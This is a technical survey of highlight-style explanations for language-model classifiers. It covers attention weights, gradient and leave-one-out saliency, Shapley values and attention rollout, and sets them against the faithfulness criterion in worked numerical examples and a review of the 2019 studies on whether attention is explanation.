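# Explanation by highlighted words: the most important inputs, and Jacovi and Goldberg's criteria for faithfulness

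## Attention weights and saliency scores in a text classifier

An explanation by highlighted words shades each word in a text more darkly the more it counted towards a language model's output, and readers take the darkest words as the reason for that output. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) states the definition of explanation that earlier studies of such displays had left implicit. On that definition, an explanation "points at the most important input tokens for a prediction (arg max)" and so accurately summarises how the model reasoned. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and arg max means the item with the highest value. One importance score per token remains the most common form of highlight explanation, according to the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026).

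The part of the definition that requires an accurate summary comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), by Jacovi and Goldberg. They call it faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning by which the model reached its prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. The two can be unrelated. *ICE* (2026), a framework for testing explanations, found no correlation in three language models between a highlight's overlap with the words people had marked and its measured faithfulness. A more recent definition, in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), is slightly less demanding because it requires only accuracy about "the model's behavior for a particular input". An outsider can observe that behavior but has to infer the reasoning.

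### From a review to a probability

Most of the argument about attention as explanation concerned small classifiers that assign a text to a class. The example below uses the notation of *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019). Its input is the film review "not a good film", and the numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic short.

The model looks up each token in a fixed vocabulary and replaces it with an embedding, a list of perhaps 300 learned numbers. For one collection of film-review sentences that Jain and Wallace used, the vocabulary has about 16,000 entries. The symbol xₜ denotes the embedding at position t. At this stage, "good" has the same embedding in every review.

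The next component is the encoder, a recurrent network that processes the text one token at a time. It keeps a running summary, the hidden state, which it updates at each step from the current embedding and the previous state. A bidirectional encoder runs two such networks, one from left to right and one from right to left, and joins their two states at each position into a single vector hₜ. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, combined this encoder with attention for translation, using both directions so that the vector at each word would summarise the words after it as well as those before it. The classifiers in the later debate mostly use the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with learned gates that control how much of the old summary survives each step.

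The attention mechanism then gives every hidden state a score and turns the scores into weights:

eₜ = v · tanh(W hₜ + b)

αₜ = exp(eₜ) / (exp(e₁) + exp(e₂) + … + exp(eₙ))

W, v and b contain learned numbers. In translation, the scoring formula has another term for the word being translated, and in question answering it has one for the question. It has no such term here because the review is the only input. The second line is the softmax function, which makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1. If the four scores are 0.69, 0, 1.79 and 0, their exponentials are roughly 2, 1, 6 and 1, which add up to 10, so the attention weights are 0.2, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1.

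Finally the model adds up the hidden states in these proportions, s = α₁h₁ + … + αₙhₙ, and a last layer turns the sum into the probability of a positive review, p = σ(θ · s). The vector θ is learned, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. (A constant term in the last layer makes no difference to the point.) Everything before σ is a plain weighted sum, so one can score each hidden state separately and take the weighted average of the scores afterwards. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, use this rearrangement to see what each state contributes. In the example:

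| Token | Attention weight | Score of its hidden state | Weight × score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| not | 0.2 | −2 | −0.4 |
| a | 0.1 | −1 | −0.1 |
| good | 0.6 | −2 | −1.2 |
| film | 0.1 | −2 | −0.2 |

The total is −1.9, which gives a probability of 0.13 for "positive" and 0.87 for "negative", so the classifier correctly labels the review negative. But a heat map that colours each token by its attention weight would show "good" as by far the darkest word, and a reader would conclude that the model classified the review as negative because of that word.

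### A weight on a state and a weight on a word

The computation is correct. The state at "good" scores −2 because the left-to-right network had already processed "not" when it got there. The weight of 0.6 belongs to a vector that contains information from all four words, but the heat map shows it under one of them. Bahdanau and his co-authors wrote in 2014 that each vector carries information about the whole sentence, with a strong focus on the words nearby. Jain and Wallace suspected that the trouble with attention heat maps comes from computing weights from states that any word may have influenced, then displaying those weights against the original words.

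For contrast, they built classifiers with an encoder that does no mixing, so each hₜ is the embedding of token t after one small layer. In such a model the four states might score −1, 0, +2 and 0. With the same weights, the total is +1.0 and the probability of "positive" is 0.73. This answer is wrong because no state combines "not" and "good". The weight of 0.6 now belongs to the word "good", but it still isn't the word's contribution to the total. The token "a" has a weight of 0.1 and contributes nothing. Attention weights are also never negative, so a heat map of them can't show that "not" and "good" push the total in opposite directions.

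To assess how thoroughly real encoders mix information between words, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured how closely the hidden states of a text line up with their own average, on a scale where 1 means that they all point the same way. On a large set of film reviews, the LSTM's states scored 0.69, compared with 0.08 for vectors in random directions. If the states are nearly alike, almost any set of weights produces nearly the same sum, so it matters little which state gets the most weight. Another result in the paper is consistent with this mixing. On restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, punctuation marks made up 11.0 per cent of the tokens but received 28.6 per cent of the attention. Mohankumar and colleagues suggest that the state at a punctuation mark holds a summary of the sentence around it, which may well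 explain why a full stop gets attention even though it is not itself a reason for a bad review.

Tutek and Šnajder ran each hidden state through the last layer alone, as if it had received all the attention, and recorded the probability of the class that the full model had correctly predicted. If only a few words carried the evidence, most states should give about 0.5. The average was 0.89 on news articles, 0.71 on short film reviews and only 0.57 on long hospital records. They then trained the news classifier with a penalty that keeps each state close to its own word's embedding. The average fell to 0.62, while the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell only from 95.9 to 95.0. So a good part of the original 0.89 came from states that had taken in information about the class from neighbouring states, and the classifier could do without most of that transfer.

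A high attention weight is still some evidence about the word at that position because, as Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) point out in *Attention is not not Explanation*, a hidden state usually retains noticeable information about the word at its own position. The strength of this evidence varies with the model and dataset, and cannot be judged from the weight alone.

### Two scores for the word itself

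A saliency score measures how much an input token, rather than a hidden state, mattered to one particular output. In this example, f(x) is the model's output for the predicted class, which is the probability of "negative".

The gradient score uses calculus. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015) applied the idea to word embeddings, after earlier work on images: near the actual input, approximate the model by a linear function and read off its slopes. An embedding of 300 numbers has 300 slopes, one for each number, and the usual way to get a single score is to take the length of that list:

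gₜ = ‖∂f(x)/∂xₜ‖

The score is the square root of the sum of the squared slopes. For an embedding of two numbers with slopes of 0.3 and −0.4, the score is 0.5. A high score means that a tiny change to the token's embedding would change the output a lot. Squaring removes the signs, so the score doesn't distinguish words that support the prediction from words that oppose it.

The leave-one-out score needs no calculus. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased words, or other parts of a model's representation, and measured the damage. For a single token:

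dₜ = f(x) − f(x₋ₜ)

where x₋ₜ is the text without token t. Suppose the probability of "negative" is 0.87 for the full review, 0.10 for "a good film", 0.70 for "not a film", 0.86 without "a" and 0.85 without "film". The leave-one-out scores are then 0.77 for "not", 0.17 for "good", 0.01 for "a" and 0.02 for "film". The arg max is "not". The attention weights of the very same model put "good" first. Deleting "not" changes every hidden state after it on the forward pass, every state before it on the backward pass (there are none here, as it happens), and all the attention weights, and the score takes in the lot.

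Some researchers delete the token and close the gap, while others set its embedding to zeros and leave the position in place. Jain and Wallace use only the size of the change in the class probabilities, not its sign. This method takes more computation than gradient scores. A text of n tokens needs n + 1 runs of the model, which means five for the toy review and 180 for a film review of average length in Jain and Wallace's data. One forward and one backward pass give all the gradient scores. Later saliency methods refine both approaches.

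Both scores reflect the whole computation from embedding to output, and each has a definite meaning, unlike an attention weight printed under a word. One measures the effect of changing a token slightly and the other the effect of removing it, so they may rank different tokens first. Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with both scores but said they did not regard either as ground truth.

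### Transformers have no single weight per token

The small classifier has one attention mechanism, so it at least gives one weight per token without further decisions. Transformers, the design behind current language models, do not. A transformer is a stack of layers, and in each layer every token's state draws on the states of other tokens in the layer below. Each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel with their own weights. The base version of BERT, a widely studied transformer from 2018, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. For an input of four tokens, that makes 144 tables of 16 weights, or 2,304 weights, compared with four in the small classifier. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses a model with 32 layers and 36 heads per layer, which yields 1,152 attention values for each pairing of a stretch of output with an image region.

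The heat map depends on the rule chosen for reducing these attention tables to one score per token. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025), a method for detecting planted triggers in text, averages the tables over all layers and heads and adds up the attention each token receives from the others. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, consider plain averaging unreliable. They learn a separate coefficient for each head, fitted so that the combined weights predict the effect of removing parts of the input.

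Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the heads within each layer and then multiply the weights through the layers, a procedure they named attention rollout. Take two layers and only the words "not" and "good". In the top layer the state that feeds the classifier gives 0.6 to the state at "good" and 0.4 to the state at "not". In the layer below, the state at "good" had drawn half its content from "not" and half from "good", while the state at "not" had drawn only on itself. Rollout gives "not" 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7 and leaves "good" with 0.3. The top layer alone would have put "good" first. (The full method also allows for the residual connections, which copy each state up to the next layer alongside the attention.)

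Abnar and Zuidema tried this on a six-layer transformer trained to predict whether the missing verb of a sentence should be singular or plural. They compared each ranking of the tokens with a version of the leave-one-out score that replaces a token with a symbol for an unknown word. The average rank correlation with those scores was 0.29 for the raw weights of the last layer and 0.71 for rollout. It was 0.69 for the raw weights of the first layer, as one would expect if mixing causes the low correlation in the last layer, because the first layer's inputs have not yet been mixed. The gain did not carry over to a transformer trained on film-review sentiment, where the last layer's correlation with gradient scores was 0.09 for the raw weights and 0.13 for rollout.

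Rollout still uses only attention weights, which are just one part of a layer. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) points out that they omit, among other things, the size of the vectors they multiply and the feed-forward network that follows, which holds most of a layer's parameters. Its test used sentences in which one known word determines the grammatical form of another, such as a plural noun that requires "these" rather than "this". BERT's raw attention weights did worse than random numbers at identifying the deciding word.

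## Before 2019: heat maps read as pointing at the most important words

People began reading attention weights as importance before transformers existed, in machine translation, where a bilingual reader can check the result. For each translated sentence, Bahdanau and colleagues drew a grid with the English words along one side and the French words along the other, and shaded each cell by its attention weight, from black for 0 to white for 1. The bright cells mostly followed the diagonal, because English and French word order is mostly the same. For "European Economic Area" the order was reversed, so "zone" lined up with "Area", and the next two French words with "Economic" and then "European". When the model translated "the" in "the man" as "l'", it gave weight to both English words, which makes sense because the form of the French article depends on the word that follows.

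Bahdanau and colleagues concluded that the grid shows which positions in the English sentence were more important for each French word. This claim went slightly beyond their formula, in which the weight expresses the importance of the vector at a position. Their evidence was four grids, three of them for randomly selected sentences. The grids agreed well with intuition about which French words translate which English words.

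Heat maps for image captions followed in *Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015). For each word of a caption, the model computes a weight for every region of the picture, and the paper presents maps of these weights as a way to visualise what the model "sees". It also uses the maps to examine wrong captions, such as "A woman holding a clock in her hand." The weight has a different meaning in each of the paper's two models. With "hard" attention, it is the probability of picking a region, and no other region's vector enters the model at that word. With "soft" attention, which the film-review classifier above also uses, it is a region's share in a mixture of all the regions.

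In *Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention*, Rocktäschel, Grefenstette and colleagues (2015) trained a model to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They presented their heat maps as showing that the model reasons over pairs of words. In one example, the first sentence mentions a pink coat and a yellow toy, and the model gives high weight to "pink", which contradicts "blue" in the second sentence. They picked their examples by hand from ten random samples per model. They also warned readers to interpret the maps with care because of their model's design. Its classifier combines the attention-weighted sum with the last hidden state, which reaches the output without passing through the attention weights, so a word with hardly any weight can still decide the answer.

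### From translation to classification

A translation model computes a new set of attention weights for each word it writes, so a reader can check whether the largest weights fall on the matching source words. A document classifier has one output and usually one set of weights, with no correct word pairs to check them against. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, nevertheless called each of these numbers an importance weight and wrote that attention provides "insight into which words and sentences contribute to the classification decision".

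Yang and colleagues supported this reading with the weights of the word "good" in Yelp reviews. These were mostly low in one-star reviews and rose with the rating, while the weights of "bad" fell. They took this as confirmation that the model captures how a word's importance depends on context, for example when "good" occurs in "not good". The pattern shows that the weights vary with context, but nobody changed a word and measured the output, so it doesn't show that the weights track a word's effect. In a review whose verdict is "not good", the word "good" may matter a great deal despite a low weight. The learned weights also seem to have added little to the model's accuracy. A version that weighted all words and all sentences equally reached 67.0 per cent accuracy on the 2013 reviews, compared with 68.2 per cent for the full model.

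Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, saw that recurrent hidden states make attention hard to interpret, and they designed a model without that problem. It predicts heart failure from a patient's past visits. Each visit's vector is a plain sum of vectors for the medical codes from that visit, and recurrent networks only compute the attention weights, so a weight belongs to one visit. Choi and colleagues find the influential visits by the largest weights, but add that the weights alone show which visit was influential "but not why". For the reason they give a second formula, in which the contribution of code k at visit j is

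αⱼ · cⱼₖ · xⱼₖ

Here xⱼₖ is 1 if the code occurs at that visit and 0 if it doesn't, and cⱼₖ combines a second set of attention weights with the output layer. By this formula, the visit with the largest attention weight α need not be the most influential. For example, if two visits have one code each, a visit with α = 0.7 and c = 0.1 contributes 0.07, while a visit with α = 0.3 and c = 2 contributes 0.6. The formula also holds the attention weights fixed, although removing a visit would change them.

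Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018) offered the most literal arg-max explanation of the period in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*. Their model assigns diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital discharge summaries of about 1,500 words, with a separate set of attention weights for each of 8,922 codes. They explained each code by extracting the four-word snippet with the highest weight, plus five words of context on either side. A physician examined snippets for 100 predicted codes, without knowing which method had produced them, and marked the ones that adequately explained the code. The physician marked 46 of the attention snippets "informative" and 22 "highly informative", and the researchers concluded that attention identifies meaningful explanations.

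One of their comparison methods weakens that conclusion. It ignores the classifier and picks the snippet whose words best match the official description of the code. It earned 48 and 20 marks, though Mullenbach and colleagues helped its score by leaving out the cases where no snippet matched at all. Its snippets satisfied the physician about as well even though they can't convey anything about the model's reasoning, so the ratings are evidence of plausibility.

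Jain and Wallace gathered these claims in 2019. They cited Xu, Choi, Mullenbach and their colleagues, among others, and acknowledged that one of the pair had made a similar claim. In their view, the claims assumed that words with high attention weights are responsible for the output. They knew of no formal evaluation of this assumption, and their own experiments provided one. To show how common the view was, they quoted *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, which calls attention an important way to explain neural models. They left out the original sentence's condition, "at least for tasks with an alignment modeled between inputs and outputs". The sentence gives translation and summarisation as examples of such tasks. Most of the later argument was about classification, which has no such alignment.

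### The two halves of the definition

The definition that Bastings and Filippova drew from this assumption has two halves. If sₜ is the importance of token t to a prediction, the first half picks out the token with the highest score,

t* = arg maxₜ sₜ

or, in a top-k explanation, the k tokens with the highest scores. The second half says that pointing at these tokens accurately summarises the model's reasoning.

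Once someone has chosen the scores, the first half only requires sorting them. The second half is a claim about the model, and it may be false. Bastings and Filippova themselves thought that a collection of separate token scores "can be called an explanation only in a very narrow sense". Two models simple enough to write down in full show how the first half can hold when the second does not.

### "Awful", "terrible" and "slow"

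Suppose a model gives a review a score of 0.9 for "negative" if it contains "awful" or "terrible", and adds 0.05 if it contains "slow". A review with all three words scores 0.95. Deleting only "awful" or only "terrible" doesn't change the score, because the other word is still there. Deleting only "slow" lowers the score to 0.90. The leave-one-out scores are therefore 0 for "awful", 0 for "terrible" and 0.05 for "slow", so "slow" ranks highest.

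Highlighting "slow" correctly identifies the single word whose deletion changes the output most, but it explains very little of why the model calls the review negative, since "slow" accounts for only 0.05 out of 0.95.

Shapley values deal with such cases by considering deletions in combination. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out how they carry over to the inputs of a model. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the tokens in the set S are present, and let n be the number of tokens. The Shapley value of token t is

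φₜ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {t}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain t. The second bracket is the change that t makes when it joins the tokens in S. The first is the probability that exactly those tokens come before t in a random order. So one can imagine starting from an empty text, switching the tokens on one at a time in random order, and recording the average change when t comes on.

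Three tokens can be ordered in six ways. "Awful" raises the output by 0.9 in the three orders where it comes before "terrible" and adds nothing in the other three. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.45, and "terrible" gets the same value. "Slow" adds 0.05 in every order.

| Token | Leave-one-out score | Output with this token alone | Shapley value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| awful | 0 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
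| terrible | 0 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| slow | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The model and the review are the same throughout the table, but the least important token in two columns is the most important in the third, so "the most important token" has no meaning unless we specify how to measure importance.

The mathematical argument for Shapley values is that no other way of scoring has all four of the following properties. The values add up to the difference between the full output and the output for an empty text, here 0.95. Tokens that play interchangeable roles get equal values, and a token that never changes the output gets 0. If one model is the sum of two others, its values are the sums of theirs. The exact formula requires a lot of computation because it needs the output for every subset of the tokens. Twenty tokens have about a million subsets, and Sarpong and Commey consider exact evaluation generally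 infeasible beyond twenty tokens, so for longer texts one averages over a random sample of orders.

Even so, the values 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05 don't reveal the rule that produced them. They would be the same if "awful" and "terrible" each added 0.45, or if the model added 0.9 only when both words occur. Yet deleting "awful" leaves the output at 0.95 under the original rule, lowers it to 0.50 under the second and to 0.05 under the third. A Shapley value averages over situations in which a word is redundant, independent or indispensable, so it doesn't show which of these the word is in the actual review. The leave-one-out scores for "awful" do distinguish the three rules, at 0, 0.45 and 0.90, but the score of 0 under the original rule misses the contribution that the Shapley value reflects.

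### "Not good"

The second example shows that models can reason differently even when the measures agree on the most important word. The output is now a sentiment score, which is negative for an unfavourable review. The first model scores "good" as +1 and "bad" as −1, and reverses the sign of whatever "not" accompanies. The second model, which has never learned negation, adds up fixed word scores: −1 for "not", 0 for "good" and −1 for "bad".

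| Text | Model that reverses signs | Model that adds word scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| not good | −1 | −1 |
| good | +1 | 0 |
| not | 0 | −1 |
| not bad | +1 | −2 |

Both models output −1 for "not good". In the reversing model, the leave-one-out score of "not" is −1 − (+1) = −2 and that of "good" is −1 − 0 = −1. In the adding model, the scores are −1 and 0. "Not" has the largest score by magnitude in both models, so an arg-max explanation would print the same word for each. But the reversing model has a rule for negation, while the adding model treats "not" as a bad word, which is why their outputs for "not bad" differ so much.

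The full set of leave-one-out scores distinguishes the two models better than the top word alone, but the full set of Shapley values doesn't. In the reversing model, "good" changes the output by +1 if it is added first and by −1 if it is added after "not", so its average is 0. "Not" changes the output by 0 or −2, an average of −1. The adding model also gives "good" a value of 0 and "not" a value of −1, so the two models' Shapley heat maps would be identical.

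The models differ on "good", which is the original review with one word missing, and importance scores are supposed to convey the effect of a missing word. The scores can't express the interaction between the two words, because the effect of "good" depends on whether "not" is there and each token gets only one number. A defender of heat maps could object that an explanation of one prediction doesn't have to predict what the model does with another text, such as "not bad". That objection has some force, but only against the last row of the table.

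### How many tokens, and compared with what?

Explaining a prediction by its top token works only if one token scores higher than all the others. In the first example, "awful" and "terrible" have equal Shapley values. Mullenbach and colleagues broke ties in the method that matched snippets to code descriptions by taking the first occurrence. Under that rule, the explanation would be whichever of the two words came first in the review, although word order doesn't affect the model's output. For about 12 per cent of the pairs of record and code in their test data, every snippet scored 0, so there was no top snippet.

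Showing more tokens helps if one knows how many to show. With k = 2, the Shapley ranking gives "awful" and "terrible", which account fairly for the 0.95. With k = 1, the reader sees only one of them and may think that the verdict depends on it. With k = 3, the highlight covers every word the model uses and no longer separates strong words from weak ones. The right k depends on both the review and the model. Jain and Wallace mention the choice of k as an obstacle to comparing only the top of two rankings. Mullenbach and colleagues chose four words because a human reader would probably mark a span of about that length. That reason concerns plausibility, not how many words the model used.

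In some designs, the model itself determines how many words are highlighted. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016), one of the works on Jain and Wallace's list, replaces the softmax function with one that can give weights of exactly zero. This function returns the non-negative weights that sum to 1 and lie closest to the raw scores. For the review "not a good film", with raw scores of 0.69, 0, 1.79 and 0, it gives "good" a weight of 1 and the other three words 0. But the hidden state at "good" still contains information from "not", so a weight of 0 for "not" doesn't mean that the word had no effect.

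*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* sets the number of highlighted words differently, by searching for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the model's decision. If the threshold for "negative" is 0.5, that set in the first example is "awful" and "terrible", which is what a reader would want to know. The method handles redundancy because it deletes words jointly, but it can still produce ties. Under the rule that requires both words, deleting either one changes the decision, so there are two smallest sets.

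Every score also depends on the reference input used for comparison. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a model that multiplies two inputs, each equal to 1. If both are 0 in the reference, each gets half the credit. If the first is 1 in the reference and only the second is 0, the second gets all the credit. Both results are correct for the reference used. The survey lists the reference input as one of five choices that affect such scores, along with what it means for an input to be absent. It also cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

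A text can be compared with many others, and the word ranked most important can depend on which one is chosen. In the reversing model, comparing "not good" with "good" gives a difference of −2, all due to "not". Comparing it with "not bad" also gives −2, but now the difference is due to having "good" instead of "bad". In the adding model this second comparison gives +1, because "good" makes the review less negative than "bad" would have. Replacing one word with another therefore distinguishes the two models, whereas Shapley values based on deletion gave them the same heat map.

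## 2019: experiments on whether attention identifies the words responsible

Three studies in 2019 tested whether the words with the highest attention weights are responsible for a model's output. They examined text classifiers, mostly with recurrent encoders like the one in the film-review example. Their conclusions differed, partly because they used "explanation" in different senses.

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if a heat map of attention weights shows why a model made its prediction, the weights should correlate with other measures of a word's importance. A different set of weights should also lead to a different prediction, because otherwise both sets would explain the prediction equally well.

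### Correlation with saliency scores

To compare two rankings of the same tokens, Jain and Wallace used Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of tokens:

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, D is the number they put in opposite orders, and the denominator is the number of pairs among n tokens. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

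In the review "not a good film", the attention weights were 0.2, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1, and the leave-one-out scores were 0.77, 0.01, 0.17 and 0.02. The two rankings agree on four of the six pairs and disagree on one, "not" and "good". The sixth pair is a tie in the attention weights. So τ is (4 − 1)/6 = 0.5, although the rankings have different top words. (Some versions of the formula adjust for ties.)

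Jain and Wallace computed τ for each text in their test data and averaged the results. Where the table gives a range, the average differed between the two predicted classes.

| Dataset | LSTM: attention and gradients | LSTM: attention and leave-one-out | Encoder without mixing: attention and gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| AG News (world or business) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
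| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes (hospital records) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| CNN (questions about news articles) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The correlations for the LSTM are weak but not zero, and on IMDB they were statistically significant for nearly every review, since a long text has so many pairs that even a weak relationship stands out from chance. The much higher values in the last column fit the suspicion that mixing between hidden states weakens the correlation, but part of the increase follows from how the gradients were computed. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed, so in a model without mixing, a word can affect the output only through its own state, multiplied by its own weight. A word with a weight near zero must therefore have a gradient near zero.

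They acknowledged that the many irrelevant words in a text might lower τ, but pointed out that this noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores. On average, that correlation was more than 0.2 higher than the correlation between attention and leave-one-out scores, except on a dataset of sentence pairs. They also conceded that attention might agree with the other measures only on the top few words.

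That concession matters a good deal for arg-max explanations, because Kendall's τ measures how closely two rankings of all the words agree, and it hardly depends on whether both put the same word first. In a review of 179 tokens, the average length in the IMDB data, the top word is in only 178 of the 15,931 pairs that τ compares. If two rankings had the same top word and were otherwise unrelated, τ would average about 0.01.

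### "Waste" and "was"

One of the IMDB reviews contains the phrase "what a waste of time". The classifier gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and its attention weights highlighted "waste". Jain and Wallace found a very different set of weights that highlighted "was" and left the output at 0.01, with everything else in the model unchanged. They argued that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction. Randomly shuffling the original weights among the words changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

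They repeated both procedures across their datasets. For the shuffling test, they shuffled each text's weights 100 times and took the median change in the output. For the other test, they searched for the weights α̃ that differ most from the original weights α while keeping the output f almost the same:

maximise JSD(α̃, α) subject to |f(α̃) − f(α)| ≤ 0.01

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is a distance between two sets of weights, from 0 for identical sets to about 0.69 for sets with all their weight on different tokens. In question answering, where the output is a choice among many possible answers, the search allowed the output to change by 0.05. For a large share of the texts, it found weights close to the maximum distance from the original weights.

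The film-review example shows how this can happen. The hidden states at "good" and "film" both score −2, so swapping their weights of 0.6 and 0.1 leaves the total at −1.9. The probability of "positive" stays at 0.13, but the darkest word in the heat map is now "film". In the version of the classifier without mixing, "good" scores +2 and "film" scores 0, so the same swap lowers the total from 1.0 to 0 and the probability from 0.73 to 0.50.

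In the LSTM, moving the large weight to "film" made no difference to the output because the states at both positions already contained the information that the review is negative. The swap therefore removes the support for the original heat map, but it gives no reason to believe that "film" is responsible for the negative label.

Jain and Wallace found one clear exception. When the classifier predicted from a hospital record that a patient had diabetes, shifting the attention weights changed the output considerably. They suspected that a few words in such records indicate diabetes very reliably, so the probability drops when those words get too little attention. For records of patients without diabetes, very different weights again gave the same output.

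They also listed objections to their own test. The attention mechanism might be very unlikely to produce the alternative weights. A prediction might also have several valid explanations. They thought the model should then highlight all of them, but accepted that others might be satisfied with one sufficient explanation.

### Erasing hidden states

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, held attention to a weaker standard. They treated a heat map as a ranking of hidden states by their importance to the output, and did not consider how the words had shaped those states. To erase a state, they set its weight to zero and scaled up the other weights so that they still summed to 1. Without the scaling, the weighted sum would shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred in training.

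Erasing the state at "good" in the film review leaves weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 on the other three states. The total becomes −1.75, and the probability of "negative" falls from 0.87 to 0.85. Deleting the word "good" from the text lowered it further, to 0.70, because erasing only the word's own state leaves the other states, which still contain information from "good". *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) found only a weak relationship between words and the hidden states at the same positions in three classification tasks, so even a correct ranking of the states may rank the words poorly.

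Serrano and Smith trained classifiers to sort questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and to predict the ratings of reviews, on scales with five or ten possible values. For the results below, they used hierarchical models, in which the last attention layer weights whole sentences. They compared the effect of erasing the sentence with the highest weight to that of erasing another sentence chosen at random.

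| Dataset | Neither erasure changes the decision | Only erasing the top sentence changes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yahoo Answers | 89.6% | 8.7% |
| IMDB | 84.2% | 12.2% |
| Amazon | 87.1% | 7.6% |
| Yelp | 87.7% | 8.9% |

Erasing a random sentence changed the decision in the remaining 2 to 5 per cent of texts, and in some of these, erasing the top sentence changed it too. So when erasing a single sentence changed the decision, that sentence was usually the one with the highest weight, which is some evidence in favour of attention. But in more than four out of five texts, the decision did not change when the top sentence was erased, even though these models usually had ten or fewer sentences to weight.

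Serrano and Smith suggested that several sentences of a text may each be enough for the decision, for example when a question mentions sport more than once. As with "awful" and "terrible", erasing one item therefore can't show whether the heat map is misleading or the text is repetitive.

Their other test accounts for repetition by erasing states one after another, from the top of a ranking down, until the decision changes. A good ranking should need few erasures. The number needed for the attention ranking means little by itself, so they compared it with the numbers for other rankings, including one by gradient. The gradient measures how much the output would change with a small change in each attention weight.

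Suppose a classifier labels a text positive if its weighted total is above zero, and three states have the following values:

| State | Attention weight | Score | Weight × score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | +3 | +0.9 |
| C | 0.2 | −1 | −0.2 |

The total is +0.7, so the label is positive. Attention ranks A first, but erasing A raises the total to +1.4, and the total turns negative only after B is erased too. Ranking by gradient puts B first, because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the score of its state. Erasing B alone brings the total to about −0.3 and changes the label. The decision therefore depends on B, while A's large weight adds nothing to the total because its state scores 0.

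In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient ranking changed the decision with fewer erasures than the attention ranking for more than half of the texts. In all 16, it needed fewer erasures at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. A ranking that often finds a smaller decisive set is enough to show that attention often fails to find the smallest one. Serrano and Smith didn't claim that gradients give the best possible ranking.

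With recurrent encoders, Serrano and Smith had to erase nearly all the states of a typical text under some rankings before the decision changed. They needed far fewer erasures when the encoder combined each word only with its close neighbours, and fewer still with no encoder. In models without an encoder, the attention ranking was about as good as the gradient ranking or better. They concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance. They limited this conclusion to text classification, because in translation almost any erasure could change some word of the output.

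Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, later found more support for attention. They estimated the mutual information between hidden states and the model's output, which measures how much one can learn about the output from a state. With an LSTM and the kind of attention described earlier, states with higher weights tended to contain more information about the output, though the order became unreliable when the weights were nearly equal. This is compatible with the erasure results, because other states may contain the same information as a highly weighted state, and erasing that state then changes little. Wen and colleagues also pooled states by rank across all texts, so their result is an average over a dataset and cannot confirm the heat map of any single text.

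### One explanation or the only one

Wiegreffe and Pinter first answered Jain and Wallace, who revised their paper during the discussion that followed, in a blog post. Later in 2019, Wiegreffe and Pinter published a full reply to the revised version. They accepted the correlation experiments as convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights.

According to Wiegreffe and Pinter, attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", so finding another set of weights with the same output doesn't refute the original set. A classifier has to condense the 179 states of an average IMDB review into a single number, and many weightings will produce the same number. They also objected that a trained component of the model computes the attention weights, and the other components have learned to work with it. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from that component and searched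 for alternatives separately for each text, so they had not shown that any model would highlight "was".

The second objection is effective against the claim that the alternative weights are an equally good explanation. It is less effective against the narrower finding that moving the weight to other words didn't affect the output. Testing whether a weight matters in the final sum requires changing it while keeping the hidden states fixed, as Serrano and Smith also did. The narrower finding is about the actual model and doesn't require a second model that would compute the new weights.

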